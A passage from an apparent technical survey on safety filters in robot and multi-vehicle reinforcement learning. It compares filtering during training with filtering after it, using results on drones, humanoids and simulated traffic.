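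Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this effect action aliasing. They define it for filters that replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one, where the safe actions form a convex set. Such a filter maps all unsafe proposals that lie straight outward from the same point on the set's boundary to that point. This erases only some of the information in the proposals. If a robot proposes 1.0 m/s forward and 0.3 m/s sideways, the filter may cut the forward part to 0.6 m/s but leave the sideways part unchanged, so the robot can still learn which way to swerve. Where two limits meet in a corner, the filter maps a wedge of proposals to one action, and the robot learns even less.

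A central filter can make matters worse. It subtracts the same amount from both robots' speeds, so proposals of 1.5 and 0.8 m/s become 0.95 and 0.25 m/s, and the robot that proposed the higher speed still gets the higher speed. If each robot earns reward for its own progress, it has a reason to exaggerate, and both end up proposing their top speed. A filter that gives each robot a fixed share doesn't create this incentive.

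### When aliasing does no harm

If the filter stays on after training, a robot is equally safe whether it proposes 0.6 or 1.5. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that keeping it on need not reduce performance either. They consider a single agent with a perfect filter, which changes an action only if the action could take the agent out of the largest set of states where it can stay safe forever. Any policy whose return is within ε of the best in the filtered environment is then also within ε of the best safe policy's return, provided it runs through the same filter. Algorithms that converge in ordinary environments also converge in the filtered one. In simulated tests, Oh and colleagues observed no violations during training, and final performance was at least as good as without a filter.

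The theorem requires a fixed environment and a perfect filter. A team has a fixed environment only if one learner controls all the agents. Barrier-function filters are rarely perfect, because they usually slow robots down earlier than necessary.

The result also concerns the policy that a convergent algorithm eventually finds, and practical algorithms can get stuck before reaching it. Suppose the best speed is 0.4 m/s, because it lets the other robot pass sooner, and the current policy proposes 1.0. If the proposal changes slightly, the filter keeps the executed speed at 0.6, so the algorithm can't learn from the change that a lower speed would be better. Random exploration helps only when the proposed speed falls below 0.6. With a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, that happens in about 2% of steps when the average proposal is 1.0, but in only about 3 steps in a million when it is 1.5.

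### The filter as environment or as policy

A designer can treat the filter as part of the environment or as part of the policy. Markgraf and colleagues compare the two for actor-critic methods, which change the policy in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. Let $u^{\text{prop}}$ be the proposed action, $u=\Phi(x,u^{\text{prop}})$ the action the filter executes in state x, and q the critic's estimate. For a policy π with parameters θ and no randomness, the two gradients are the averages of

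$$\text{environment: }\;\nabla_\theta\pi\;\nabla_{u^{\text{prop}}}\,q(x,u^{\text{prop}}),\qquad \text{policy: }\;\nabla_\theta\pi\;\nabla_{u^{\text{prop}}}\Phi\;\nabla_{u}\,q(x,u).$$

In the first formula, the critic estimates the value of proposed actions. An exact critic would give proposals of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.5 m/s the same value, because the filter reduces them all to 0.6 m/s, so its slope there would be zero. In the second formula, the critic estimates the value of executed actions only, and its slope at 0.6 m/s may well indicate that slower is better. But the formula multiplies that slope by the filter's derivative, which is zero for every proposal above 0.6 m/s because changing the proposal doesn't change the executed speed.

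| | Filter as environment | Filter as policy |
|---|---|---|
| Action the critic evaluates | Proposed | Executed |
| Reason the gradient vanishes | Flat critic | Zero derivative of the filter |
| Change to the learning algorithm | None | Differentiation through the filter |
| Usual remedy | Penalty in the reward | Extra term in the policy's loss |

Both approaches have the same best achievable return. Markgraf and colleagues prove that they make exactly the same updates when the policy is stochastic and the critic estimates only the value of states, as in the common algorithm A2C. The choice matters for deterministic policies because real critics are never exact. An inexact critic can have some slope where the true value is flat, and this sometimes moves the policy in a useful direction, whereas the filter's zero derivative does not depend on the critic's accuracy.

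Experiments with TD3, an algorithm whose policy has no randomness, fit this explanation. Markgraf and colleagues tested single agents on four tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering past obstacles and managing a building's energy use. Treating the filter as part of the policy worked slightly better for the pendulum but clearly worse on the other three tasks, where several training runs failed to converge.

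The choice also affects which action the algorithm stores. On-policy methods, which learn only from the current policy's own actions, have to store the proposal, as Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) explain in *Safety Filtering While Training*. If a robot proposes 1.0 and drives at 0.6, storing 0.6 would credit an action that the policy didn't choose. Xu and colleagues therefore store each vehicle's proposal and its probability, although the vehicle executes the filtered control. Off-policy methods can also learn from actions that the current policy didn't choose, so they may store the executed action and treat the filter as an expert to copy. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) showed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* that such corrections generally disrupt Q-learning, an off-policy method, unless designers adapt it. Policy-gradient methods need only simple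 changes to keep their gradients unbiased.

### Penalizing interventions

The most common remedy is an intervention penalty, which lowers the reward according to how much the filter changed the action:

$$r' = r - w\,\lVert u^{\text{prop}}-u\rVert^2.$$

The designer chooses the weight w. The table applies the formula with w = 1 to a robot whose reward equals its executed speed.

| Proposed speed | Executed speed | Reward | Reward after penalty |
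|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s | 0.4 m/s | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 m/s | 0.6 m/s | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 m/s | 0.6 m/s | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.6 m/s | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.6 m/s | 0.60 | −0.21 |

The values are no longer flat, and the fastest safe proposal now has the highest value. The penalty also replaces the signal from an ordinary collision penalty, which never applies while the filter prevents every collision. A correction still shows that a proposal was unsafe, and by how much.

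Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried several kinds of penalty on a quadrotor and got the best results with the squared correction. They argue that the best policy under such a penalty never triggers the filter, because proposing the corrected action directly would earn the same reward without the deduction. They add that real training may not find this policy, so the trained policy is not guaranteed to be safe without the filter.

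The weight needs tuning, like any penalty coefficient. Markgraf and colleagues tried four weights between 0.1 and 2. With A2C, the penalty clearly helped on the pendulum and the quadrotor, helped slightly in energy management, and did slight harm in the obstacle task. The best safe route in that task runs close to the obstacles, where random exploration keeps triggering the filter, so a penalty probably pushes the agent onto a longer route.

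A penalty in the reward doesn't help when the filter is part of the policy, because the derivative of the filter is still zero. Designers can instead add the squared correction directly to the policy's loss, but this moves proposals only as far as the boundary of the safe set and doesn't account for later corrections. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts future penalties from the proposed action, so that its gradient bypasses the filter. With one of these two changes, treating the filter as part of the policy matched or beat the penalized environment on every task, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

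Teams of agents have a further problem that these single-agent experiments couldn't show. Suppose one robot proposes a speed of 1.5 m/s and another proposes 0.5 m/s. A central filter reduces both by 0.4, to 1.1 and 0.1 m/s, so both robots receive the same penalty, even though the slower one proposed less than an equal share of the allowed total. The slower robot can't avoid the penalty unless it knows what the other is about to propose. Gadipudi and colleagues prove a related limit, that a policy without information about its neighbour's intention can't exactly reproduce a central filter's correction, however long it trains.

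The decentralized filter of Xu and colleagues avoids this, because no vehicle's correction depends on the others' proposals. Their penalty adds up the filter's changes to the vehicle's next speed and steering angle, each divided by the maximum speed or angle. If the filter lowers a car's acceleration by 3 m/s² for 0.1 seconds, the next speed changes by 0.3 m/s, or about 2% of the 50 km/h limit. The penalty grows in proportion to the correction rather than to its square, so its slope doesn't shrink when corrections are small. Xu and colleagues use it both to restore the missing gradient and to make the policy safer in case it later runs without the filter.

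### A reward based on the barrier condition

*CBF-RL*, a method for single robots by Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), aims from the outset at policies that run without a filter. During training, a barrier-function filter corrects the robot's actions and a safety term is added to the reward:

$$r_{\text{cbf}}=\min\{\nabla h\cdot u^{\text{prop}}+\alpha h,\;0\}+\Big(e^{-\lVert u^{\text{prop}}-u\rVert^2/\sigma^2}-1\Big).$$

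The first part is zero if the proposal meets the barrier condition and otherwise equals minus the size of the violation. The second part is an intervention penalty of at most 1, so a few extreme proposals can't outweigh the rest of the reward. For example, if the gain is 2, a robot 0.6 metres beyond its safety distance from a wall may approach at up to 1.2 m/s. If it proposes 1.5 m/s, the first part is −0.3 and, with σ = 0.5, the second is also about −0.3.

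Yang and colleagues measured how often a simulated robot reached its goal in 1,000 random environments without hitting an obstacle.

| Safety measures in training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not reported | 51.4% |

The policy trained with only a filter did worse without it than a policy trained with no safety measures, which had at least experienced collisions. The table also suggests that the robot learned nearly everything it needed for running without a filter from the reward, since adding the filter in training raised success by less than one percentage point. The filter mainly prevented violations during training and sped up convergence. It helped more under random disturbances, where success was 91.7% with the filter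 in training and 87.6% without it. Yang and colleagues also tested the combined method on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, which avoided obstacles and climbed stairs up to 30 centimetres high without a filter.

### Learning from executed actions, then imitating the filter

Gadipudi and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, apply these ideas to teams of robots. They want to use a central filter only during training, after which each robot acts on what it senses nearby. They identify two separate obstacles, aliasing and a lack of data from dangerous situations.

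To avoid aliasing, the robots learn only from executed actions. Ordinary Q-learning doesn't allow this, because it looks for the best possible next action, and that search includes unsafe proposals whose true consequences nobody has observed. Sending every candidate through the filter would take about 8,000 quadratic programs per training step, or roughly 3 seconds. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), by Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), needs no such search:

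1. The critic estimates the value of each executed action from the reward and the estimated value of the next state.
2. A second network estimates the value of each state from the actions executed there, but gives more weight to those that turned out well. If half of the actions were worth 0 and half 10, the plain average would be 5. With the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 used in the study, the estimate is 7.
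3. The policy imitates the executed actions, and favours those that did better than the state's estimated value. An action that was better by 0.5 counts about 4.5 times as much as one that was merely typical.

The policy therefore never imitates a proposal that the filter rejected.

The data still contain no near-collisions, because the filter prevented them. Without the filter, the policy makes small errors that bring robots closer together than they ever were in training, and it has not learned how to act there. Gadipudi and colleagues fill this gap with artificial states, which no robot has to enter. At every update, they create 256 situations. In 40% of these, they place robots within 0.6 metres of an obstacle, a wall or one another and point them towards it. The rest are recorded states, half of them with random changes. A simple controller proposes an action that heads for the goal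 and sidesteps obstacles, the filter corrects it, and the policy learns to imitate the result.

This step, called filter distillation, differs from DAgger, the usual way of learning from an expert. In DAgger, the learner acts on its own and the expert says afterwards what it should have done. Letting the learner act on its own would be dangerous here. The policy also accepts any number of neighbours, so a network trained with three robots can run on twenty.

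### From training loss to collision probability

Gadipudi and colleagues use a chain of inequalities to connect the imitation loss to the risk of collision through the excess ν. This is how much faster than the permitted rate a safety margin shrinks under the unfiltered policy. The argument for robots that control their velocity directly is as follows.

1. The excess for an obstacle is at most the distance between the policy's action and the filter's action. For a pair of robots, it is at most √2 times that distance.
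2. If h is the margin, α the gain and Δt the length of a step, then $h_{t+1}\ge(1-\alpha\Delta t)\,h_t-\Delta t\,\nu_t$. If the excess never rises above $\bar\nu$, the margin never falls below $-\bar\nu/\alpha$.
3. The filter keeps a buffer ρ, so a collision requires h to fall below −ρ. The probability of this at any given step is at most

$$\frac{C\;\mathbb{E}[\nu^2]}{(\alpha\rho)^2},$$

where the average is over the states used for imitation.

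The second step is the strongest part of the argument because it shows that errors don't build up over time. Once a robot is inside the buffer, the barrier condition requires it to back away, and to do so faster the deeper it is. A constant error therefore holds it at a fixed depth instead of carrying it further in. With the study's gain of 3 per second and its obstacle buffer of 7.5 centimetres, a policy whose excess always stays below 0.225 m/s never hits an obstacle. Two robots never collide if each stays within 0.3 m/s of its own half of the condition, so neither needs information about the other's intended motion.

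The constant C expresses the assumption of coverage, which is that the deployed robots encounter any kind of situation at most C times as often as the training procedure sampled it. If the robots often meet in a narrow gap that training never sampled, no finite C exists and the last step of the proof fails. A larger team breaks the assumption as stated, because training with three robots never includes a third neighbour. The proof also works under a weaker condition on the average squared excess, but checking that condition requires running the unfiltered policy, and the designers could then count the collisions directly.

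With the reported values, the bound is also too loose to certify safety. For one group of policies with five robots, Gadipudi and colleagues report a root-mean-square excess of 0.05 m/s. With the obstacle buffer above and C = 1, the bound on collision probability is about 5% per step for each constraint. An episode can last 1,000 steps, so the bound for the whole episode exceeds 100%. If the bound is calculated from the imitation loss itself, it exceeds 100% for a single step. In tests, these policies collided in 0.7% of episodes.

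The chain is more useful for explaining what to reduce. Gadipudi and colleagues checked it on 75 trained policies, and every inequality they tested held. Among the 21 policies for velocity-controlled robots, those with a lower imitation loss tended to have fewer collisions (rank correlation 0.86).

The theory is weaker for robots that control their acceleration. The bound gains an extra term for the time between control steps, and a sideways approach designed to be difficult used up 8 to 10 centimetres of a 10-centimetre buffer. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore rely on measurements for these robots. They also don't claim a guarantee during training, although no collisions occurred in any training run.

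### How the policies did without the filter

The main experiments used simulated disc-shaped robots with a radius of 15 centimetres in an arena 10 metres wide. The robots started on a circle and had to reach the opposite side, so they all crossed near the obstacles in the middle. The table shows how acceleration-controlled robots that sensed only their surroundings performed when Gadipudi and colleagues removed parts of their method. SAC (soft actor-critic) is a standard algorithm that, in this case, learned from raw proposals with the filter as part of the environment. The researchers trained every policy with three robots and tested it without the filter in 300 episodes per setting.

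| Training method | Collisions, 3 robots and 4 obstacles | Goals reached | Collisions, 16 robots and 2 obstacles | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| IQL | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% |
| SAC and imitation | 0% | 95.4% | 13.0% | 99.6% |
| IQL and imitation | 0% | 93.4% | 7.0% | 99.6% |
| Imitation only | 0% | 93.2% | 2.0% | 92.6% |

Collision figures are percentages of episodes, and goal figures are percentages of robots. Switching from SAC to IQL removed most of the collisions with three robots, which supports the diagnosis of aliasing. The incentive to exaggerate may also explain part of SAC's failure, since each robot earned its own reward under a central filter. But IQL alone did not help with 16 robots, where crowding produced situations absent from the filtered data.

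With three robots, imitating the filter reduced collisions to zero under either algorithm, and SAC then reached slightly more goals than IQL. So the learning algorithm seems to matter much less once the policy imitates the filter. With 16 robots, IQL had about half as many collisions as SAC, but pure imitation had the fewest.

Reinforcement learning mainly helps robots reach their goals, and a designer can give up some of that benefit to make larger teams safer by giving imitation more weight. When imitation had a fifth of its usual weight, three robots reached 97.9% of their goals, still without a collision, but 16 robots collided in 36% of episodes. With twice the usual weight, 16 robots collided in 1.3% of episodes.

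Across both types of dynamics, the full method with local sensing had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes, though only 1,200 of these involved more than one robot. Policies that observed the whole scene collided in 7 to 8% of episodes with three robots and four obstacles. These policies also used a simpler network, so it isn't clear that local sensing made the robots safer.

The same policies worked fairly well in larger teams without retraining. Teams of up to 8 robots had no collisions. With random starting points and goals, the collision rate stayed below 1% for teams of up to 16 robots and reached 3.3% at 20. When all robots had to cross in the middle, only teams of more than 12 had collisions.

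In the same simulator, three robots trained with CBF-RL collided in 3 to 21% of episodes when they controlled velocity and in 23 to 67% when they controlled acceleration. With four obstacles, they reached at most 12% of their goals, and leaving the filter on hardly helped. Gadipudi and colleagues blame the barrier reward, since it penalizes approaching any constraint too fast and every route through a crowded crossing approaches one. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CBF-RL, which Yang and colleagues designed for one robot and trained with PPO. The Berkeley version used SAC, and its penalty weight was chosen from three values, each tested in a single training run.

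Gadipudi and colleagues then flew the acceleration-controlled policies on Crazyflie drones without a filter. In 17 of 18 flights, including both flights with five drones, every drone reached its goal without contact. With only 18 flights, the true failure rate could still be as high as 24% at 95% confidence. In the remaining flight, two drones touched in a narrow opening between obstacles. They had followed their commands accurately, so the error was in the policy.

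The drones flew at a fixed height, and a motion-capture system supplied their positions. The method treats every robot as a disc with known dynamics, and both the corrections during training and the examples for imitation depend on that model. If a real robot brakes more slowly than the model predicts, the policy will have learned to brake too late, and no filter corrects it after training.

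## Filtering during training compared with filtering after it

A designer with a safety filter decides separately whether to run it while the agents train and whether to run it after deployment. The table describes the four combinations for a recursively feasible filter that relies on a correct model.

| Training | Deployment | Guarantee | What the policy learns | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
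| No filter | No filter | None | The task, and whatever the reward or its own collisions teach it about danger | Collisions in training and afterwards |
| No filter | Filter (post-hoc) | No violations after deployment | The task without the filter's limits | Collisions in training, frequent interventions, deadlock |
| Filter | No filter | No violations in training | The task in a world where something corrects its mistakes | Collisions after deployment, if the policy relies on the filter |
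| Filter | Filter | No violations at any time | The task within the filter's limits | Slower training steps, remaining interventions |

A lack of collisions during training is no evidence that the filter can be removed afterward. The SAC robots in the previous section had no collisions in training, but they collided in 98.3% of episodes without their filter.

### One drone in all four combinations

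Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured all four combinations with a single simulated drone. The drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds and earned up to 1 point at each of 250 time steps for being close to the planned position. The position limits were 5% tighter than the figure, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would break them. The filter checked 20 steps ahead and accepted an action only if a safe trajectory still existed after it.

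| Training | Training steps in violation | Return without filter | Return with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 82.8% | 222 | 200 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 67.0% | 222 | 210 |
| Filter, intervention penalty with weight 1 | 0.22% | 31 | 214 |
| Filter, intervention penalty with weight 10 | 0.22% | 211 | 211 |

The policies trained without a filter had the highest returns when they also flew without one, but they did so by crossing the limits. Adding the filter afterwards stopped every violation and lowered their returns by 12 to 22 points. The policy trained with the filter and a penalty weight of 1 had the best return with the filter on, but could hardly fly the figure without it. A weight of 10 removed most of this dependence and lowered the return by about 3 points. All the policies sometimes broke the limits when they flew without the filter.

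Training with the filter raised the filtered return by 7% compared with training without any penalty, but by only 2% compared with the best violation penalty. The 2% gain is smaller than the variation between training runs and starting positions. Unlike the other training, the filtered training also started every episode from a state that the filter could keep safe. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that these safe starts improved the return considerably, so the filter doesn't account for the whole difference.

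Drones that train without a filter can also fly jerkily when one is added afterward. The policy repeatedly chooses actions that would cross a limit and the filter overrides them, which control engineers call chattering. Motor commands changed about twice as fast after unpenalized training as after filtered training with weight 1. Penalizing violations also reduced chattering, and a penalty of 0.1 produced smoother commands than filtered training with weight 1.

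Filtered training took five times as long per step because the filter had to solve an optimisation problem at each step. It needed only 40% as many steps to pass a return of 200, but still used about twice the computing time in this fast simulator. On a real drone, where each step takes the same time with or without a filter, needing fewer steps would matter more.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then trained policies in a more realistic simulator and flew them on a real Crazyflie with the filter on. Out of a possible 375 points, the drone earned 264 after unpenalized training, 312 after training with a violation penalty and 316 after filtered training with weight 1. The unpenalized policy lost more on the real drone than in simulation, perhaps because the filter had to allow for larger model errors and so intervened earlier. As in simulation, the policy trained with a well-chosen penalty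 came close to the one trained with the filter.

### Teaching cars about danger without a filter

Xu and colleagues first trained their cars without a filter, so the cars had to learn safe driving from the reward. Xu and Alrifaee (2026) had already tried a reward based on a barrier condition in *Beyond Safety Filtering*. If the cars' joint action violates the condition, they lose points in proportion to the violation, up to a maximum, but they still execute the action unchanged.

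They compared this reward with two common rules of thumb at a simulated intersection. One penalizes short distances between cars, and the other penalizes a short time to collision, which is the time until two cars would touch if neither changed its velocity. Over 60 seconds, the final score added 1 for each car that reached its exit and subtracted 1 for each collision and a little for rough driving.

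| Reward in training | Average score over all settings | Standard deviation between settings | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier condition | 7.2 | 1.1 | 8.5 |
| Time to collision | −2.3 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| Distance | −2.8 | 3.3 | 4.5 |

The barrier reward scored much better on average, but a well-tuned time-to-collision reward came within 10% of it, so the barrier reward's main advantage was that it needed less tuning. It also had only one safety setting to choose, whereas the others had two. The score combines exits and collisions, so it doesn't show how many collisions the policies caused.

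Xu and Alrifaee also calculated how strongly a filter would have corrected the best policies, without applying the corrections. The correction measured 1.3% for policies trained with the barrier reward, 1.9% with the time-to-collision reward and 10.0% with the distance reward. Policies can thus learn to need little correction from a filter that was not used in their training.

Later experiments by Xu and colleagues weaken the case for that study's barrier reward. They trained ten policies with each of three rewards and tested them without a filter. On the training map, policies trained with an updated barrier reward had 0.71 collisions per km, compared with 0.86 for those trained with a time-to-collision reward. On a new map, the barrier policies had more collisions (1.61 per km against 1.27). Like many barrier filters, the barrier reward is computed only one step ahead, so it penalizes an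 action only when a violation is close.

A new reward, which checks whether all the cars could still brake to a stop, reduced these figures to 0.05 and 0.59. The cars drove more slowly with this reward, at about 39% of the speed limit in training compared with 47 to 51%, but about as many reached their exits. The collisions on the new map show why Xu and colleagues still wanted a filter.

### Adding a filter to unsafe policies

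Xu and colleagues tested post-hoc filters on policies they had deliberately chosen for driving badly. These were the ten policies trained with the time-to-collision reward, taken at iteration 100 of 500, when the cars drove fast and often collided. Each policy ran with each filter three times on the familiar map and three times on the new one, for one minute per run, which gave 60 runs per filter.

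| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the safety guarantee | Switches to full braking per 1,000 vehicle steps | Cars reaching their exit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 | – | 0.87 |
| Five filters that look one step ahead | 0.25 to 1.22 | 60 each | – | 0.75 to 1.12 |
| Backup filter with a fixed horizon | 0 | 14 | 3.3 | 1.19 |
| Shield that replaces unsafe actions with full braking | 0 | 0 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
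| Backup-Horizon CBF | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

A run lost the guarantee if the planned braking manoeuvre would have been unsafe at some point. In runs that used a one-step filter, every collision followed a step in which the filter's quadratic program had no solution. These filters had to relax their constraints in 18 to 59% of steps.

One variant of the new filter kept the exact shapes of the cars and the road but looked only one step ahead, and its cars had 0.61 collisions per km. Another kept the braking prediction but used simplified car shapes, and its cars had no collisions. So the collisions came from looking ahead too little, not from inaccurate shapes. A third variant, which used the faulty split described in the section on barrier functions, lost the guarantee in 4 of the 60 runs, although no collision followed.

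The shield was just as safe as the Backup-Horizon CBF but switched to full braking 20 times as often, because it has no milder correction. A central version of the new filter had the same safety and traffic flow as the decentralized version, but with 20 or more cars it needed longer than the 0.1 seconds available per step. The decentralized version took about 13 milliseconds in this test.

Traffic flowed better with a good filter than without one, partly because a car that collides in this simulator starts again on a new route and never reaches its exit. The comparison shows that the filter didn't bring traffic to a standstill, even with very unsafe policies, but not that filters make good drivers faster.

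### Fine-tuning with the filter in the loop

Xu and colleagues continued to train the same ten policies, each on both maps, which gave 20 runs per method. In the filtered runs, the policy also received a penalty for interventions.

| Fine-tuning method | Collisions per km during fine-tuning | Collisions per km afterwards, without a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Policies before fine-tuning | – | 0.89 |
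| No filter, time-to-collision reward | 2.29 | 0.59 |
| No filter, reward based on the braking check | 0.96 | About 0.04 |
| Best one-step filter | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Backup filter with a fixed horizon | 0 | 0.07 |
| Shield with full braking | 0 | 0.04 |
| Backup-Horizon CBF | 0 | 0.04 |

Each run covered 5.7 hours of simulated traffic with 12 or 16 cars. If the cars averaged half the speed limit, they drove about 2,000 km per run. At that distance, 2.29 collisions per km would mean about 4,600 collisions per run by the study's count, and 0.96 would mean about 1,900. All three filters that check a braking manoeuvre prevented every collision. The fixed-horizon filter, the older one from the second section, lost its guarantee in nearly every run, so it avoided collisions partly by luck.

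Without a filter, the same policies on the same two maps had 1.39 collisions per km in the post-hoc test but 0.89 at the start of the fine-tuning test. Xu and colleagues don't explain the difference, but run length may explain it. Runs lasted one minute in the post-hoc test and eight minutes in the fine-tuning test. Short runs give more weight to the first moments after all the cars appear at random positions, which may be more dangerous than settled traffic. Chance alone seems unlikely to explain the difference, because by a rough estimate both figures are based on hundreds of collisions. The right baseline is therefore 0.89 for fine-tuning and 1.39 for the post-hoc filters.

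Filtered fine-tuning reduced collisions by 95% when the policies were run without a filter, and most of the improvement came within the first 40 of 100 iterations. The number of cars reaching their exits without a filter also rose, from 0.86 to 1.02 per second, so the policies didn't avoid collisions by standing still. But unfiltered fine-tuning with the reward based on the braking check made the policies about equally safe. This suggests that the policies became safer by learning which actions were dangerous, whether from a reward or from a penalty for interventions. The filter's own contribution was to prevent collisions while they learned. An experiment with the filter but without the penalty would have tested this explanation directly.

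With the filter still on, the fine-tuned policies also needed fewer corrections. The filter changed 6.1% of their actions, compared with 13.7% for the original policies. At ten actions per second, that is one correction per car every 1.6 seconds instead of every 0.7 seconds. Switches to full braking fell from 3.1 to 0.23 per 1,000 vehicle steps, or from one every half minute per car to one every seven minutes. Some of this improvement may come from the extra training itself, because Xu and colleagues didn't test the filter on policies fine-tuned without it.

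At 0.04 collisions per km, a car without a filter averages one counted collision every 25 km. That is far too many for real traffic, so the fine-tuned policies still need their filter after deployment.

Xu and colleagues compared the policies, with the filter on, to human drivers at the real roundabout that one of their maps was based on. They replaced all 1,264 recorded cars and vans with simulated ones that entered at the same times and followed the same routes. Over 115 km, the simulated vehicles had no collisions, and the median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds. The simulated vehicles stopped before entering the roundabout 2% of the time, compared with 14% for the human drivers.

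Part of this gain comes from driving that people would find rude or alarming. The policies had an even chance of entering ahead of a car 1.4 seconds away, while human drivers had an even chance at 3.9 seconds. The simulated cars could accept such small gaps because each knew the others' states and routes, which a human driver can only guess. The filter doesn't enforce the right of way, so a car in the roundabout sometimes had to brake for one entering it. Sudden changes in acceleration were also about four times as strong as in human driving.

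All these simulations met the filter's assumptions, so the absence of collisions confirms the proof and the software but doesn't show how the cars would behave on a real road. The original policies also learned to drive without a filter and had 2.2 to 2.8 collisions per km when Xu and colleagues took them over. Nobody has shown that these cars could have learned with the filter on from the beginning.

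### The case for adding the filter afterwards

Post-hoc filtering separates verifying safety from training the policy, which are hard to do together. The proof for a filter like the Backup-Horizon CBF does not depend on the policy, so engineers can verify the filter once and then retrain or replace the policy freely. Such a filter is also much easier to check than a neural network that chooses every action. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (Xu, Che and Alrifaee, 2025) presents a filter that corrects the controls proposed by any motion planner, learned or programmed, to keep a single car within its road boundaries. The filter can run up to 40 times per second.

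In a simulator, exploring without a filter is also harmless and can be more informative, because the agents experience the consequences of mistakes and can try unusual but useful manoeuvres that a filter might block. Yang and colleagues warn that filtering can restrict exploration too aggressively for robots with many joints, such as humanoids. Choi and colleagues found that a strict filter held back learning in their drones. A policy trained without a filter also works better if a filter added later fails. The drone trained without a filter could still fly its figure unfiltered, while the one trained with a filter and a weak penalty could not.

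Filtering only after training can perform nearly as well as filtering during it. When the drone was trained with a suitable violation penalty and filtered only afterwards, its return was within 2% of the best result from filtered training, both in simulation and in real flight.

### Where post-hoc filtering falls short

A filter can guarantee safety with any policy only if it always finds a safe action. The single-car filter by Xu, Che and Alrifaee uses a condition that looks one step ahead, and in the later tests such conditions left filters without a solution. This happens more often with unsafe policies because they approach the limits fast. Verifying a filter separately is therefore of little use if the proof assumes that the filter's optimization problem can be solved.

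A filter that prevents every collision may still leave the agents unable to do their task, because it corrects the next action but doesn't plan a new route. Suppose a robot trained without a filter has learned to take a short cut through a gap 50 centimetres wide, and a filter added after training blocks any gap narrower than 60 centimetres. The robot gets stuck at the gap because its policy keeps proposing to drive forward and the filter keeps stopping it. A robot that trains with the filter earns no reward at the gap, so it has an incentive to look for a detour.

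With several robots, the others can close the gap. In the constraint-manifold experiments described earlier, agents with a safe controller also often got stuck unless they had learned their targets with the controller active.

The theorem of Oh and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it covers only policies that are close to optimal with the filter on. A policy that is optimal without the filter may perform poorly with it. Experiments in *FAITH* (2026), which learns a filter and a policy together, support this. When the policy no longer trained through the filter, the policy's return fell because it didn't adapt to the corrections. Safety also fell slightly, possibly because the policy proposed more unsafe actions, which made a good filter harder to learn.

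The same experiments suggest that a designer can verify a filter first and still train every new policy with it, so post-hoc filtering is not the only way to reuse a verified filter. When a finished filter was held fixed, a new policy trained through it did about as well as the original pair, and safety was at least 99.98% in both environments.

Filtered training also has limits. *FAITH* had to learn its filter from data, so it lacks the kind of proof that Xu and colleagues give. Nor does a filter make every early episode useful. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a drifting car at first strayed so far from its path that episodes ended early, despite heavy corrections. As the policy learned, the episodes became longer and the corrections smaller, and training converged faster than without the filter.

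### When to combine them

Whether to filter during training or only after it depends mainly on where the agents make their mistakes. If they train entirely in a simulator and the filter will stay on afterward, designers can reasonably train without it and add it at the end. They should then use a reward that penalizes agents for approaching danger, and test whether the filtered agents still complete their task. If the filter intervenes often or the agents get stuck, the obvious next step is to train them further in the simulator with the filter on.

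A filter added after training can't prevent constraint violations while agents are learning on real machines. In that case, the sequence used by Xu and colleagues makes sense. They train agents first in a simulator without a filter, then at the new site with one, and deploy them with the same filter. The intervention penalty belongs in the second stage. With the drone, a low penalty weight gave the best return with the filter on but left the policy reliant on it, so the right weight also depends on how likely the filter is to fail.

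Some robots can't run a filter reliably after deployment. Yang and colleagues argue that humanoid robots have too little spare computing time and only a noisy estimate of their own position. Other robots may be unable to exchange the information a central filter needs. In these cases, designers can use the filter in simulated training and then remove it, but they have to prepare the policy for its removal. Yang and colleagues did this with a safety reward, and Gadipudi and colleagues did it with artificial near-collisions. Designers also have to count collisions with the filter switched off, because the deployed robots' safety will depend on the policy alone.

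## How safety during training is measured

Studies may count very different events as violations. In one simulator, a violation is a crash between two cars, while in another it is a walking robot coming within 9 metres of an obstacle. The counts also depend on which episodes the researchers include.

### What the test environments count

In Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, Gu and colleagues divide a walking robot's joints among the agents. The HalfCheetah robot has to run along a corridor and incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends less than 9 metres from a moving bomb. This cost measures time spent near the bomb, not damage. A robot that stays 8.9 metres away for 100 steps has a cost of 100, while one that runs right up to the bomb and leaves the 9-metre zone after three steps has a cost of 3.

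Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite divides the joints of robot arms among the agents. In the lifting and stacking tasks, the cost is 1 whenever the gripper is within 2 centimetres of the table. In another task, two arms fit a peg into a hole, and the cost depends on where the peg is relative to the hole. That task comes closest to involving contact between separate agents, but neither suite assigns a cost when one agent hits another.

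Li and Azizan used the same walking robots with different constraints. They modelled their tasks partly on those of Gu and colleagues and partly on Safety-Gymnasium, a 2023 benchmark by Ji and colleagues. Their HalfCheetah must not tip over or exceed a speed limit, although it earns its reward by running fast. These tasks don't test collisions between agents either.

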